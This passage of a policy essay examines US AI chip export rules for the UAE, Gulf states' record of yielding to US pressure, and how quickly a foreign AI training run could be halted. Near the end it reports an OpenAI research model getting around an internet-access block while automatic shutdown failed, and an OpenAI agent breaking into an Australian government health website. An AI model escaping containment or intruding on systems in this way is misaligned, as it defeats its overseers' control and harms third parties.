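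The newest hardware could also be the hardest to maintain, as the newest aircraft were for Russian airlines. Nvidia's recent racks link 72 chips tightly, so one failed chip makes the whole group less useful for large models. At Meta's failure rate, such a rack would have its first chip failure after about eight weeks on average, and *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* predicts that the newer machines will fail more often than Meta's did. Few second-hand parts would be available.

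However, a host can take risks with chips that an airline can't take with planes. An accelerator failure doesn't endanger lives, so the host can run each chip until it breaks. A cluster can also run at roughly 95% of its speed after losing 5% of its chips, whereas a plane missing one engine can't fly. But if the chips needed a permit to run, they would stop when it expired, even if they were in good condition. The seized jets had no such lock.

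A jet from 2022 still carries as many passengers as it did then, but if chip performance doubled every two years, the 83,400 chips left after 24 months would do the work of only about 41,700 new ones. During a general pause, however, the newer clusters elsewhere would be idle while the old cluster kept running.

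## The American AI Exports Program and the 2026 chip rule for the UAE

Boeing and Airbus could put pressure on Russia's airlines because those airlines had bought Western jets for decades. The US government hopes other countries will come to rely on American AI in a similar way, and since July 2025 it has had an export program to encourage this. A year later, it also made advanced chips much easier to send to the UAE. Both policies assume that Washington gains more influence over a country by supplying it than by refusing to. But in November 2026, President Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centers abroad.

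### What the program sells

Trump ordered the program's creation on July 23, 2025, in Executive Order 14320. It promotes AI as a complete set, the "American AI stack", instead of as separate chips and services. According to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*, a "full-stack" package includes:

- hardware, such as chips and servers;
- software, including AI models and security systems;
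- technology for handling data, such as pipelines and labeling systems;
- services, such as cloud computing and networking.

Proposals also had to include AI applications for particular sectors. A foreign health ministry, for example, might buy the chips, the cloud service and a diagnostic tool from one group of American companies.

Such a group is called a consortium, and companies form it themselves. The International Trade Administration, the part of the Commerce Department that runs the program, took proposals from April 1 to June 30, 2026. Approved packages go on what the program's website calls a "menu" for US officials to offer foreign buyers. Companies will also be able to form a consortium for a single deal, and it will need to cover only the layers the deal requires.

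The federal support looks more modest than it did at first, partly because it now includes referrals for financing rather than loans. Axios' *How Trump's planned AI exports program works* (2025) reported that accepted companies would get federal loans, government investment and faster licensing. Under Commerce's later call for proposals, a designated package "may" receive diplomatic backing, priority in license reviews and referrals for federal financing, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

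Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). As of July 6, the Commerce Secretary had not decided on them, and no approval seems to have become public since, so there are no publicly known exports by which to judge the program.

### How a buyer is supposed to become dependent

William Kimmitt, the under secretary in charge, said in the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) that "America's continued global leadership in AI depends on our ability to export our AI". Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program* explains that the program also aims to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. Supporters of the Gulf deals say more openly that these countries will depend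 on the United States instead. They argue that a buyer who installs the American stack will find it expensive to leave and will need a steady supply of updates and new chips that it can't get elsewhere, so it will give way when Washington objects to something it is doing.

The strength of this pressure depends on the cost of switching. Suppose a country would lose $2 billion a year without its American AI systems, and could replace them with Chinese ones in two years for $5 billion. A complete cutoff would cost it about $9 billion, and a credible threat of one could win concessions worth up to that amount. If better Chinese products reduced the switch to six months and $1 billion, the cutoff would cost only $2 billion. Washington would have lost more than three-quarters of its leverage, even if the country still used as much American AI as before.

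The cutoff would cost that country about $5.5 million in the first 24 hours, which is very little for a government that has decided to keep a frontier training run going. The government might still give in at once because it could foresee the later costs. But it could also continue the run for a few weeks while it waited to find out whether Washington was serious.

American companies can withdraw some layers of the stack much faster than others. The replacement times below are rough guesses.

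| Layer | How fast the American side can withdraw it | How long the buyer needs to replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Model served from servers the company controls | Minutes to hours | Days to weeks, perhaps with a worse model |
| Model copied to the buyer's own servers, without expiring keys | It can only stop the updates | The old copy keeps working |
| Cloud service run by an American company in the buyer's country | Minutes to hours, while the company controls the logins | Months |
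| Chips already installed | It can't, unless they have a lock | Years, as they wear out |
| New chips | At once | Years, unless another supplier appears |

The model is the easiest layer for Washington to take away, but it is also the easiest to replace. Chips are hard to replace, but Washington would find it almost impossible to take them away. It could do the most damage quickly through the cloud service, which is also the layer most exposed to interference by the host country.

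Updates matter less than the theory suggests. The threat of losing them should worry a company that sells AI services, because its business will suffer if its models are a year old, but it should not worry a host that only wants to finish a training run.

China's open models can already replace the American models in the stack, but its chips can't yet replace American chips. Rainey (2026) reports in *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies That Build Them* that Trump puts the American lead in chipmaking at ten years. Even a four-year lead would cover most of the working life of the chips now going to Abu Dhabi. But a buyer who takes only American chips, as the single-deal consortium would allow, has much less to lose from a US government order than one who takes the whole American stack.

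Each time Washington uses foreign buyers' dependence on American models, it also weakens that dependence. In June 2026 it made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 while the Commerce Department was still accepting applications to export American models. Any government considering those exports could see that it might lose access to an American model overnight, for reasons unrelated to its own conduct. The sensible precaution is to keep a copy of an open model ready, which makes a buyer harder to pressure the next time.

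The program is still reasonable, because most of its customers will never host a frontier training run and influence that builds over ten years is useful in competing with China for markets. For a country that does host one, Commerce could approve a package only if the American operator kept the top-level logins outside the host state and the model weights required keys that expire. Companies that wanted federal backing would have a reason to agree, though some buyers would presumably look elsewhere.

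### The diffusion rule that never took effect

The Biden administration's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion of January 2025 was more restrictive. It would have required a license for advanced chips almost everywhere, with exceptions for buyers who accepted security conditions. It would also have restricted location directly. An American cloud company that wanted a general authorization to build abroad would have had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one country outside a small group of close allies, which did not include the UAE.

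Chip companies and several partner governments protested against the framework. The Trump administration never enforced it and at first promised a replacement. Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress on July 14, 2026 that there would be none, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). By then the US had issued a separate rule for the UAE, which Morgan Lewis expects to become the template for other Gulf states.

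### Who in the UAE gets chips without a license

In its rule of July 10, 2026, BIS upgraded the UAE's general status, which makes it easier to export things like drones and satellite parts to the country. The upgrade "does not by itself free up AI chip exports", according to Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE*. For chips, BIS made a list of approved entities, and a shipment avoids the license requirement only if the final recipient and every end user are on it. Some press reports wrongly described the rule as ending licenses for the UAE, as Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) points out.

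| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without a license? | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42, its cloud business | Yes | April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | None |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | No, but BIS intends to review applications favorably | – |
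| State-owned corporations, government contractors and everyone else | No, unless BIS adds them to the list | – |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had been requiring licenses only for certain groups of countries, and it was now removing the UAE from one of them. To keep the requirement for unlisted Emirati buyers, it relied on the diffusion rule's worldwide license requirement, which it had otherwise refused to enforce, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains. In November, BIS rescinded that worldwide requirement too. It described its new country controls as an addition to the current ones, so it presumably meant to keep the UAE restriction.

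The top row of the table deserves more attention because US export controls cover transfers between users inside a country as well as shipments across borders. If the Emirati state seized OpenAI's chips and gave them to its Ministry of Defense, BIS would already have approved the new user. Read literally, the chip rule would not require a license for that transfer. The United States could object on many other grounds, and BIS could take the ministry off the list. Still, it is strange to give the most secure place on the list to the party best able to carry out a takeover.

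The terms for G42 and Core42 are tighter. They have until April 6, 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, to "become U.S. companies". If they don't, they must apply to stay on the list. In the version published by the Federal Register, this condition appears only in the rule's introductory explanation. Under the note attached to the list, their approval expires on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise, with no exception for becoming U.S. companies. Becoming U.S. companies might therefore not be enough to keep their approval without a further decision from BIS.

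Morgan Lewis notes that BIS did not define what "becoming a US company" means. G42 might create a parent company in Delaware and change nothing else, move its headquarters and senior managers to the United States, or sell a majority of its shares to Americans.

The Delaware parent would be the cheapest of these options but would give Washington the least control, because US-person rules don't bind a subsidiary incorporated abroad. The Abu Dhabi firm that employed the technicians and held the logins would still be foreign. If it became a branch of the American parent instead, the rules would bind it directly.

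Missing the deadline would not be a disaster for G42 either. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide on an application, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The Defense Department, which normally helps review export licenses for sensitive technology, has no stated role.

Being on the list does not exempt G42 and the Emirati government from controls on how the chips are used. They still need a license to pass advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent, and the controls on weapons work and on renting computing power to Chinese companies also apply to them. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE who works with the local authorities on such cases.

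All these restrictions concern China, other countries under arms embargoes, and weapons. An American company that trained its own frontier model in Abu Dhabi would not normally violate any of them. Neither would a host state that kept the training run going for civilian purposes after the US government had ordered a halt.

### What Washington gave up and what it gained

Case-by-case licensing let Washington refuse each large shipment before it left the United States, and the chips stayed there until officials approved their export. Now the chips go to Abu Dhabi unless officials decide to stop them.

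BIS expects the rule to eliminate about 50 license applications of all kinds a year and to save exporters $950 in paperwork. Each application would have given BIS a chance to ask for better security, fewer local administrators or a different site.

Commerce could reverse the change quickly, because export-control rules are exempt from the usual public comment and waiting period. This one took effect on the day BIS released it. The political decision to reverse it would probably take much longer. If the UAE is receiving 500,000 chips a year, the quota that Patel and colleagues described, another 125,000 would arrive during three months of debate in Washington, enough for a frontier cluster.

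Washington gained more authority over companies. G42 has a reason to put at least part of itself under American law, and the eight American companies have a privilege they would not want to lose. The November rule follows the same pattern. According to Morrison Foerster, it requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies with an American headquarters or parent if the exporters report the shipments. The diffusion rule would have limited how much American companies could build in a given country, whereas the 2026 rules depend mostly on the nationality of the company that builds.

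That is reasonable if the aim is to keep chips away from China, since Microsoft has far more to lose from smuggling than an unknown reseller does. It is a weaker basis for a halt, because the people running a site may not obey those with authority over the company, as Nexperia found in Dongguan.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) justifies the rule on the grounds that the UAE is a Major Defense Partner, supported the United States in the war with Iran, has promised to prevent the misuse of American technology, and will match its AI investments at home with investments in American AI infrastructure. The last of these may be the most useful in a crisis, because BIS puts Emirati investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion, and Washington could freeze much of that without help from anyone in Abu Dhabi. A freeze wouldn't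 stop a training run, but it would hurt the UAE much sooner than losing next year's chips would.

The rule permits much more than critics of the 2025 deals were willing to accept. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wanted a tight limit on the chips that Emirati firms received, but the July rule sets no limit for a listed recipient. It may also make it easier for the Emirati state to buy into American technology companies. Morgan Lewis's lawyers think the UAE government could now avoid some mandatory filings with the US committee that reviews foreign investments. If the Emirati state held shares in an operator, Washington would be less able to rely on that operator to carry out US policy, whatever its nationality.

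### The "tremendous tax" of November 2026

On November 20, 2026, Trump told a White House press conference, "We're not going to allow companies to build data centers in other countries," then said they could but would pay "a tremendous tax". He said he had not told his own officials but was telling them now (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He mentioned a planned data center in Finland that his administration would not allow.

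His reason was that "China will take all of them", as quoted in Newsday's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (2026). It isn't clear whether he meant that China would seize the buildings, steal what was inside or win the business. On any of these readings, the president whose administration had negotiated the Gulf deals was now arguing that a data center's location matters.

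Trump gave no rate, start date or legal authority for the tax he threatened, according to Inquisitr's *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on companies building data centers abroad* (2026). A new tax would need an act of Congress. Commerce could penalize a company much sooner in other ways, such as removing it from the UAE list so that it needed a license for every shipment of advanced chips.

The Express Tribune's *Trump says US to penalize firms building data centers abroad* (2026), a Reuters report, warned that Trump's threat could disrupt American companies' expansion overseas. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) described it as a new policy risk for $153 billion of planned projects in the region. No order, bill or draft regulation seems to have followed by early December.

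The tax would be hard to reconcile with nearly everything else the administration was doing. Commerce had 78 applications to help American companies sell AI infrastructure abroad. Five days before the press conference, Commerce had declared a commitment to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The exemption for American companies in Malaysia and four other countries was one day old.

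The July rule encourages G42 to become an American company by April 2027. But Trump's tax might then apply to it, because it would be an American company building data centers abroad.

The United States could adopt a coherent policy of selling chips and models to foreign buyers while requiring its own companies to keep their largest clusters at home, which is close to what Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy recommended. A frontier training run in Texas avoids the problems of one in Abu Dhabi because American courts and police can enforce a halt order on the spot. But Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy also suggested Finland as one of the alternatives to the Gulf, and Trump did not distinguish between Finland and the Gulf in his threat.

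Keeping the clusters in the United States also requires sites for them. American voters had just shown considerable hostility to data centers in the midterms, and Trump used the same press conference to urge communities to accept them and make the companies pay. The day before, the Senate had passed a bill to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines. If the bill becomes law and works, American companies would have less reason to build abroad, so the tax would cost them less.

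The larger risk is that the tax would change who runs the foreign clusters without reducing their number. If American companies had to pay it and Emirati ones did not, OpenAI and Oracle would have a reason to let G42 run a site and rent computing power from it. G42's staff would then hold the logins, and Washington would lose the American operator it needs to halt the site quickly.

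## Gulf dependence on Washington, tested by pressure and war

If G42 ran a cluster itself, Washington would probably need the Emirati government's help to stop the work quickly. It could expect some help, because Gulf rulers rely on the United States for air defenses and fighter jets as well as AI chips. But since 2021 they have mostly given in to US pressure only when doing so required little sacrifice. The main exception came in May 2026, when Saudi Arabia defied Washington during a war but reversed its decision within days.

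### American requests before the war

Washington's clearest success involves G42. The company used Huawei equipment, and US officials feared that American technology would leak to China through the company. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Microsoft invested in G42 four months later. White House officials welcomed the deal because it pushed G42 to unwind its ties with Huawei, according to *Silicon Statecraft* (2025), an essay in War on the Rocks by US Army veteran Kody McKinley. Complying was also good business for G42, which lost a supplier but gained access to better chips.

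The UAE was less reliable over Khalifa port, near Abu Dhabi, where the Chinese shipping company Cosco runs a container terminal. In November 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that US intelligence agencies had found China secretly building what they suspected was a military facility there. American officials protested, and the UAE stopped the work while denying that the site was military. In April 2023 the *Washington Post*, citing leaked US intelligence documents, reported that construction had resumed by December 2022. A host that stops an AI training run on request could likewise restart it once Washington's attention had moved on, and a training run is much harder to see from a satellite than a building site.

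In December 2021 the UAE suspended talks on a $23 billion arms package that included up to 50 F-35 fighters. Washington wanted assurances that China could not learn the jet's secrets, partly because Huawei supplied Emirati phone networks, and it wanted limits on how the UAE used the planes. An Emirati official blamed technical requirements, cost and "sovereign operational restrictions". Earlier that month the UAE had ordered 80 Rafale fighters from France. The Rafale is less advanced than the F-35 but came with fewer conditions.

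Saudi Arabia refused an American request more openly in October 2022. President Biden had visited the kingdom in July, hoping for more oil, but OPEC+, which includes the OPEC exporters, Russia and others, cut its production targets by 2 million barrels a day, about 2% of world supply. The Saudi foreign ministry later disclosed that Washington had asked for a month's delay, which would have moved the decision past the US midterm elections. Biden promised "consequences", but hardly any followed. The next month his administration told a US court that the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, had immunity from a lawsuit over the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi.

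### Promises to Qatar and Saudi Arabia

On September 9, 2025, Israel bombed Hamas officials in Doha, the capital of Qatar, which hosts the largest US air base in the region. Three weeks later President Trump signed an executive order promising that the United States would regard any armed attack on Qatar's territory, sovereignty or critical infrastructure as a threat to its own peace and security. The order allows a military response if necessary. (A data center could presumably count as critical infrastructure.)

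When the Saudi crown prince visited in November 2025, Washington signed a defense agreement with Saudi Arabia, named it a major non-NATO ally and promised it F-35s. During the same visit, the Commerce Department authorized exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to both G42 and Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, according to Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*.

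The US Senate has not approved either promise of protection as a treaty, so a later president could drop either one fairly easily. Both are also based on the assumption that the danger comes from a war started by others, but the next attacks on the Gulf followed a war that the United States and Israel had started.

### The drone strikes of March 1, 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026, in what the Americans called Operation Epic Fury. The next day, Iranian drones damaged three data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Amazon first said that "objects" had caused sparks and fire, but on March 2 it confirmed that drones had directly hit two facilities in the UAE and that another had struck near a third in Bahrain (w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (2026)). The attacks disrupted about 60 AWS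 services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*.

In July Iran claimed another hit, this time with cruise missiles, on what it called Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain (TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*). In September Amazon gave up on several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE, but was still trying to restore two others in the UAE. Most customers of the Emirati sites had moved their work elsewhere using backups or data they could still reach. In Bahrain, Amazon said it had "exhausted every option" for recovering any data customers had not already moved (Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026)). A company could also lose a partly trained model if it kept the only recent copy at such a site.

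Iran had no legal claim on these data centers and no staff or logins there, yet it stopped them immediately, some permanently. The host states kept the damaged buildings, so in the terms used for Stargate UAE, this was a halt without a takeover. The US military could presumably do the same to a seized cluster, but that would mean bombing a country that hosts US forces, which is hard to imagine except as a last resort.

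American bases were vulnerable as well. An Iranian attack on Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia on March 27 wounded several US service members and damaged refueling planes, according to AP's *U.S. troops wounded, planes damaged in Iranian strike on Saudi air base* (2026). *U.S. Bases in the Gulf Have Lost Their Sanctuary*, an analysis from the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, reports that Iran badly damaged the US naval base in Bahrain, forcing American ships to use Diego Garcia, more than 2,000 miles away. It also cites a Reuters count of at least 135 attacks on 84 critical infrastructure sites across the Gulf.

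The United States used up between half and two-thirds of its stock of certain missile interceptors while helping to defend the Gulf states, and replacing them could take at least five years. Drones and missiles still got through, and many people in the Gulf thought Washington had brought the attacks on them. *Analysis-Gulf recalibrates as Iran emerges intact from war* (Nakhoul, 2026) found in June that Gulf confidence in American protection was "deeply shaken".

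A deal that month to end the war lasted only a few weeks. *Iran renews attacks on Gulf states after another night of US strikes* (Choukeir, Alashray and colleagues, 2026) reported that by July 18 the United States had bombed Iran for seven nights in a row and Iran was again attacking America's Gulf allies. When Gulf leaders met Trump in New York in September, they feared both a wider war and less American protection. *Gulf leaders meet Trump with two fears* (Al Lawati and Anderson, 2026) reported that they had already talked him out of one major escalation. So the rulers who depended on Washington for their defense could also influence its decisions about war.

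### Saudi Arabia closes its airspace

American commanders needed permission from several governments to fight Iran, and each of them allowed something different:

- Saudi Arabia repeatedly said that nobody could use its territory or airspace to attack Iran. In practice it let US aircraft fly from Prince Sultan Air Base to support the war, and let planes based in nearby countries cross its airspace.
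- The US military depended on Kuwait for overflight, and on Oman for overflight and naval supplies.
- Bahrain and Qatar hosted the main American naval base and air base in the Gulf.
- The UAE went further than the others and attacked Iran itself early in the war. Saudi officials complained to Washington about this, fearing that Iran would retaliate against energy plants across the region.

The details on Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Oman come from IntelliNews' *Saudi Arabia denied US access to bases* and AFP. Saudi Arabia's conduct differed from its public position, which suggests that the crown prince was willing to help as long as his help was not too visible to Iran or his own subjects.

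His willingness ended in May. A ceasefire had held since April, but Iran still controlled the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Gulf. On May 3, Trump announced Project Freedom, a mission to guide stranded ships through the strait. It began the next day. New Lines Magazine reports that two ships got through, though Trump had promised hundreds. Trump paused the mission on May 5.

Saudi Arabia barred American military planes from taking off from Prince Sultan or flying over the country, according to an NBC report summarized in Jewish Insider's *Saudi Arabia denied U.S. use of airbases for Project Freedom* (2026). Kuwait also suspended access, Middle East Eye's *Gulf states derailed Trump's 'Project Freedom' by cutting US access* reported. On some routes, the planes could not reach the strait without this access.

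The crown prince halted an American operation in about two days without seizing anything. The aircraft, pilots and commanders were all American, and nobody suggests that Saudi troops blocked the runway. Washington stopped flying, presumably because ignoring Saudi Arabia would have put every other permission it had in the region at risk.

Accounts differ on what happened next. Trump said at the time that he had paused the mission because talks with Iran were going well. According to a summary on the Russian-language site IsraelInfo, the *New York Times* reported that calls from Trump, Vice President Vance and others did not change the crown prince's mind, and that his refusal pushed Trump toward a deal with Iran. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House threatened to withhold interceptors that Saudi Arabia needed against Iranian missiles and drones, and that Riyadh backed down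 (The Jerusalem Post's *US, Saudi Arabia clashed during Iran war over Operation Project Freedom*). By May 7 Saudi Arabia and Kuwait had reportedly lifted the restrictions (Bernama's *Saudi Arabia, Kuwait Lift Restrictions On Us Military Access To Bases, Airspace* (2026)). The mission then resumed in secret, according to Magid's *US said weighing pulling troops from Saudi Arabia* (2026).

These accounts are mostly compatible. The crown prince may have resisted the phone calls and then given in to the threat, while the mission never returned to its original, public form. But the account of the threat relies on anonymous American and Arab officials, and the Americans had an obvious reason to say it worked. If the threat did work, Washington reversed a Gulf ruler's decision in about two days, on a matter he believed could lead Iran to fire missiles at his country.

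It also left some bitterness. By July the United States was considering moving some of its forces from Saudi Arabia to countries that had helped more.

### How the UAE turned its help into chips

The UAE was one of those countries, and the US rewarded it with the chip rule of July 10. The official notice credited the UAE with "a key role advancing U.S. interests" in Operation Epic Fury (quoted in Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*).

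The UAE may well have fought because it wanted to, as it had its own quarrel with Iran, which since 1971 has held three islands that the UAE claims. Its part in the war is therefore weak evidence that Gulf states which depend on Washington do as it asks. Its request for chips is more revealing, because the UAE used Washington's need for help in the war to get something that Washington had been holding back. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, as summarized in The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access*, Sheikh Tahnoun and other officials had lobbied for the chips for years, and they approached the White House directly after the war began. They cited India, which won better trade terms after becoming a major US defense partner in 2016.

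Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that a good partner against Iran may not be able to keep a data center secure. The reward also left Washington with less to offer next time. It can still threaten to take the privilege away, but the UAE already has some of the chips.

Other critics pointed to financial ties between the UAE and Trump's family. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, had used a digital currency issued by a firm linked to the family to pay for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The new rule promised MGX a favorable review of its chip applications. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, said it looked like an illegal "pay-to-play scheme", while the White House denied any conflict of interest. Even if the deal was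 proper, such ties could make an Emirati ruler doubt that Trump would cut the UAE off.

### Which requests the rulers refused

The table lists the five disputes in rough order of how much the ruler stood to lose by giving in.

| Dispute | What the ruler stood to lose by complying | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| G42 and Huawei, 2023–24 | A supplier, in exchange for a better one | Complied |
| Khalifa port, 2021 | Some goodwill in Beijing | Stopped work, then reportedly resumed within about a year |
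| F-35 conditions, 2021 | Some control over his own air force | Refused and bought French jets |
| OPEC+ cut, 2022 | Oil income, about two-thirds of Saudi state revenue that year | Refused |
| Project Freedom, 2026 | Safety from Iranian attack | Refused, then reportedly gave in within days |

This kind of ranking easily becomes circular if a matter is judged vital because the ruler refused. The top and bottom of the table seem sound, since changing a supplier plainly matters less than keeping the state's main income or avoiding a war. The order of the port and the fighter jets is more doubtful.

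In the first four disputes, compliance becomes less likely as the stakes rise. The last one breaks the pattern, probably because Washington's threat was more specific. Biden never specified the consequences he threatened in 2022, but in 2026 the White House reportedly threatened to withhold something that Saudi Arabia might need that week and that no other country could quickly supply. Compliance seems to depend less on how much the ruler cares about a demand than on whether the penalty for refusing is immediate and worse than complying.

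Five cases are too few to prove this. The rulers also had reasons to think refusing would do them little harm. The UAE reportedly restarted work at Khalifa and dropped its plan to buy the F-35, and five years later it had better access to American chips than ever. Saudi Arabia cut oil production against Biden's wishes, and three years later Trump promised it the F-35.

### Why threatening future chips is slow

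Suppose a ruler would gain *G* by continuing a training run, would lose *L* if Washington carried out its threat, and thinks the chance of that is *p*. The threat should work if *p* × *L* is greater than *G*. If the run is worth $3 billion to the ruler and a lasting ban on new chips would cost $20 billion, the ruler should stop once they put the chance of a ban above 15%, a threshold that sounds easy to reach.

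But the ruler may expect Washington to lift a ban after two months, as part of the next deal. The ban might then cost only $1 billion, and it would not be worth avoiding even if it were certain.

Timing can also weaken the threat to withhold chips. Suppose the run needs another 40 days and the next shipment of chips is due in 60. The ruler can finish the run and apologize without missing a delivery. Washington could prevent this by announcing that it would withhold a month's worth of chips for each day of defiance. At the UAE's reported quota of 500,000 chips a year, the UAE would lose about 42,000 chips for each day it continued, and more than three years of deliveries after 40 days. The growing penalty would give the ruler a reason to stop on each of those days, but only if the ruler believed that such a long ban would last.

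A long ban would also hurt the American companies that are due to operate most of the chips. If Washington banned all shipments, those companies would have to find buildings and electricity for their chips elsewhere, and they would lobby hard against the ban. If Washington exempted them, it would withhold only the fifth of the chips meant for G42, so the UAE would lose about 8,300 chips for each day of defiance instead of 42,000.

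A country under attack uses up its interceptors, and Saudi Arabia could run short within days, whereas a computing cluster keeps working for years without new chips. The reported threat in May concerned interceptors. Chips don't appear in the accounts of it, although Humain was waiting for many of them.

Withholding interceptors would have endangered Americans too, since they were living at the Saudi bases Iran had been attacking. The threat may still have been believable because stocks were so low that other countries and other US bases badly wanted the same missiles. That shortage will last for years, which makes a threat to send interceptors elsewhere more convincing but also makes a promise of protection worth less.

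The UAE could threaten Washington in return by closing its airspace, as Saudi Arabia did, or by moving some of its American investments elsewhere. In a war with Iran, the UAE would need interceptors more, so withholding them would be Washington's fastest threat. But the United States would also need Emirati help more, so a quarrel would hurt it most at that point.

Whether the UAE would defy an order to halt an AI training run probably depends on whose run it was. If OpenAI was training its own model, the UAE would lose some rent and prestige by letting the run stop, which is closer to the Huawei case than to the oil cut. I expect it would comply, perhaps after asking for something in return.

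A general pause on frontier training would be more painful. Billions of dollars' worth of Emirati buildings and turbines would stand partly idle, and Emirati officials would surely first ask whether China was stopping too. If G42 was training a model for the Emirati state, an American order to stop would resemble the F-35 conditions, because it would limit what the UAE could do with its own equipment. The UAE rejected those conditions, but it could buy French jets instead, and it doesn't yet have an equally good alternative to Nvidia.

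### Can the Gulf turn to China instead?

McKinley argues in War on the Rocks that dependence can give Washington "real veto power when security lines are crossed". The G42 deal combined money with audits, an American board seat and Microsoft's cloud system. McKinley wants future contracts to include automatic penalties: a partner who let restricted vendors or staff near the machines would lose computing power until it fixed the problem. This would solve part of the timing problem, because nobody in Washington would have to make a political decision first. But such a penalty would work only on a service Microsoft runs, not on chips G42 runs itself.

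The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, also thinks the United States has the stronger position for now. It puts Huawei's best chip two to three years behind America's, but says Beijing may close the gap in a few years. It also calls the relationship interdependent, since the United States needs Gulf energy and capital while the Gulf needs American chips and skills. It estimates that the Gulf could install 5% to 10% of the world's new AI chips over the next decade, an amount that would be useful to American companies but that Washington could manage without.

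The argument against relying on Gulf dependence is that Gulf states can use China as leverage against Washington without leaving the American side. Huawei opened a cloud region in Riyadh in 2023. According to McKinley, when the Biden administration proposed new checks on foreign customers of American clouds, Gulf buyers used the Huawei site to bargain for better prices and terms, though he found no documented wave of customers moving to Huawei. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told The Cipher Brief that China was the largest trading partner of both the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

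Hedging with China has worked well for the UAE in winning concessions from Washington, but it would help less in an open break. A ruler who kept a cluster running against an American order would have to rely on the chips China could deliver, and in 2026 those would have been too few to replace Nvidia's. Washington can therefore still do the UAE serious damage if the two fall out. Better Chinese chips would help Abu Dhabi both in bargaining and in a break.

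### Chip supplies at the end of 2026

Saudi Arabia's refusal in May doesn't seem to have reduced its access to chips much. The July rule gave only the UAE license-free access, but in October Humain and Nvidia announced plans for about 27,000 more chips and up to 84 megawatts of computing capacity. Work was due to start by the end of the year, with larger deployments from mid-2027. The planned chips are a small part of the 600,000 that Humain said in November 2025 it wanted, and the announcement doesn't show that any were delivered. Still, Washington apparently kept its quarrel over the airspace separate from its chip policy.

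Supplies to the whole region looked less certain in November, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that the Gulf deals rested on agreements between governments and would survive. Sam Winter-Levy expected Nvidia to honor its contracts but to pay more attention to who was using the chips. Nvidia reinstated Huang less than two weeks after he left. The larger risk for the Gulf was Congress, which was using the affair to push for tighter chip controls. An American threat would be more believable if it were written into law than if it relied on a president's word, because Gulf rulers couldn't remove it by calling the White House, but a law would also be slower to change in a crisis.

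The war may have slowed the Abu Dhabi campus more than American policy has. In mid-September OpenAI had still not signed a lease there, according to *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* article on MSN. American and Emirati officials had presented OpenAI as the first tenant, with plans to take a fifth of the campus eventually, but the deal appeared to have stalled. The agreements OpenAI signed in Abu Dhabi in November seem mostly to concern the use of its models, so the lease may still be unsigned.

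If it is, OpenAI has a much better bargaining position now than it will have after moving in. G42 needs a tenant for its buildings, and OpenAI could require, as a condition of the lease, that the logins and keys be controlled from the United States. Washington could press OpenAI to insist on this. The UAE might well agree, because it would give up little unless it planned to defy a halt order.

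## OpenAI's 2026 pause and the speed of an AI crisis

If OpenAI kept the logins and keys in the United States, it could stop its own work in Abu Dhabi about as fast as it can anywhere else. In September 2026, one of its research models got around a block on internet access. Monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for more than two and a half hours after the alarm until somebody stopped it by hand.

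Two months later OpenAI described a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That is fast enough for most emergencies if the company recognizes the emergency and wants to stop the model. In June, however, an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health website in Australia, and the company didn't tell the Australian government for 83 days.

### Eleven days without frontier training

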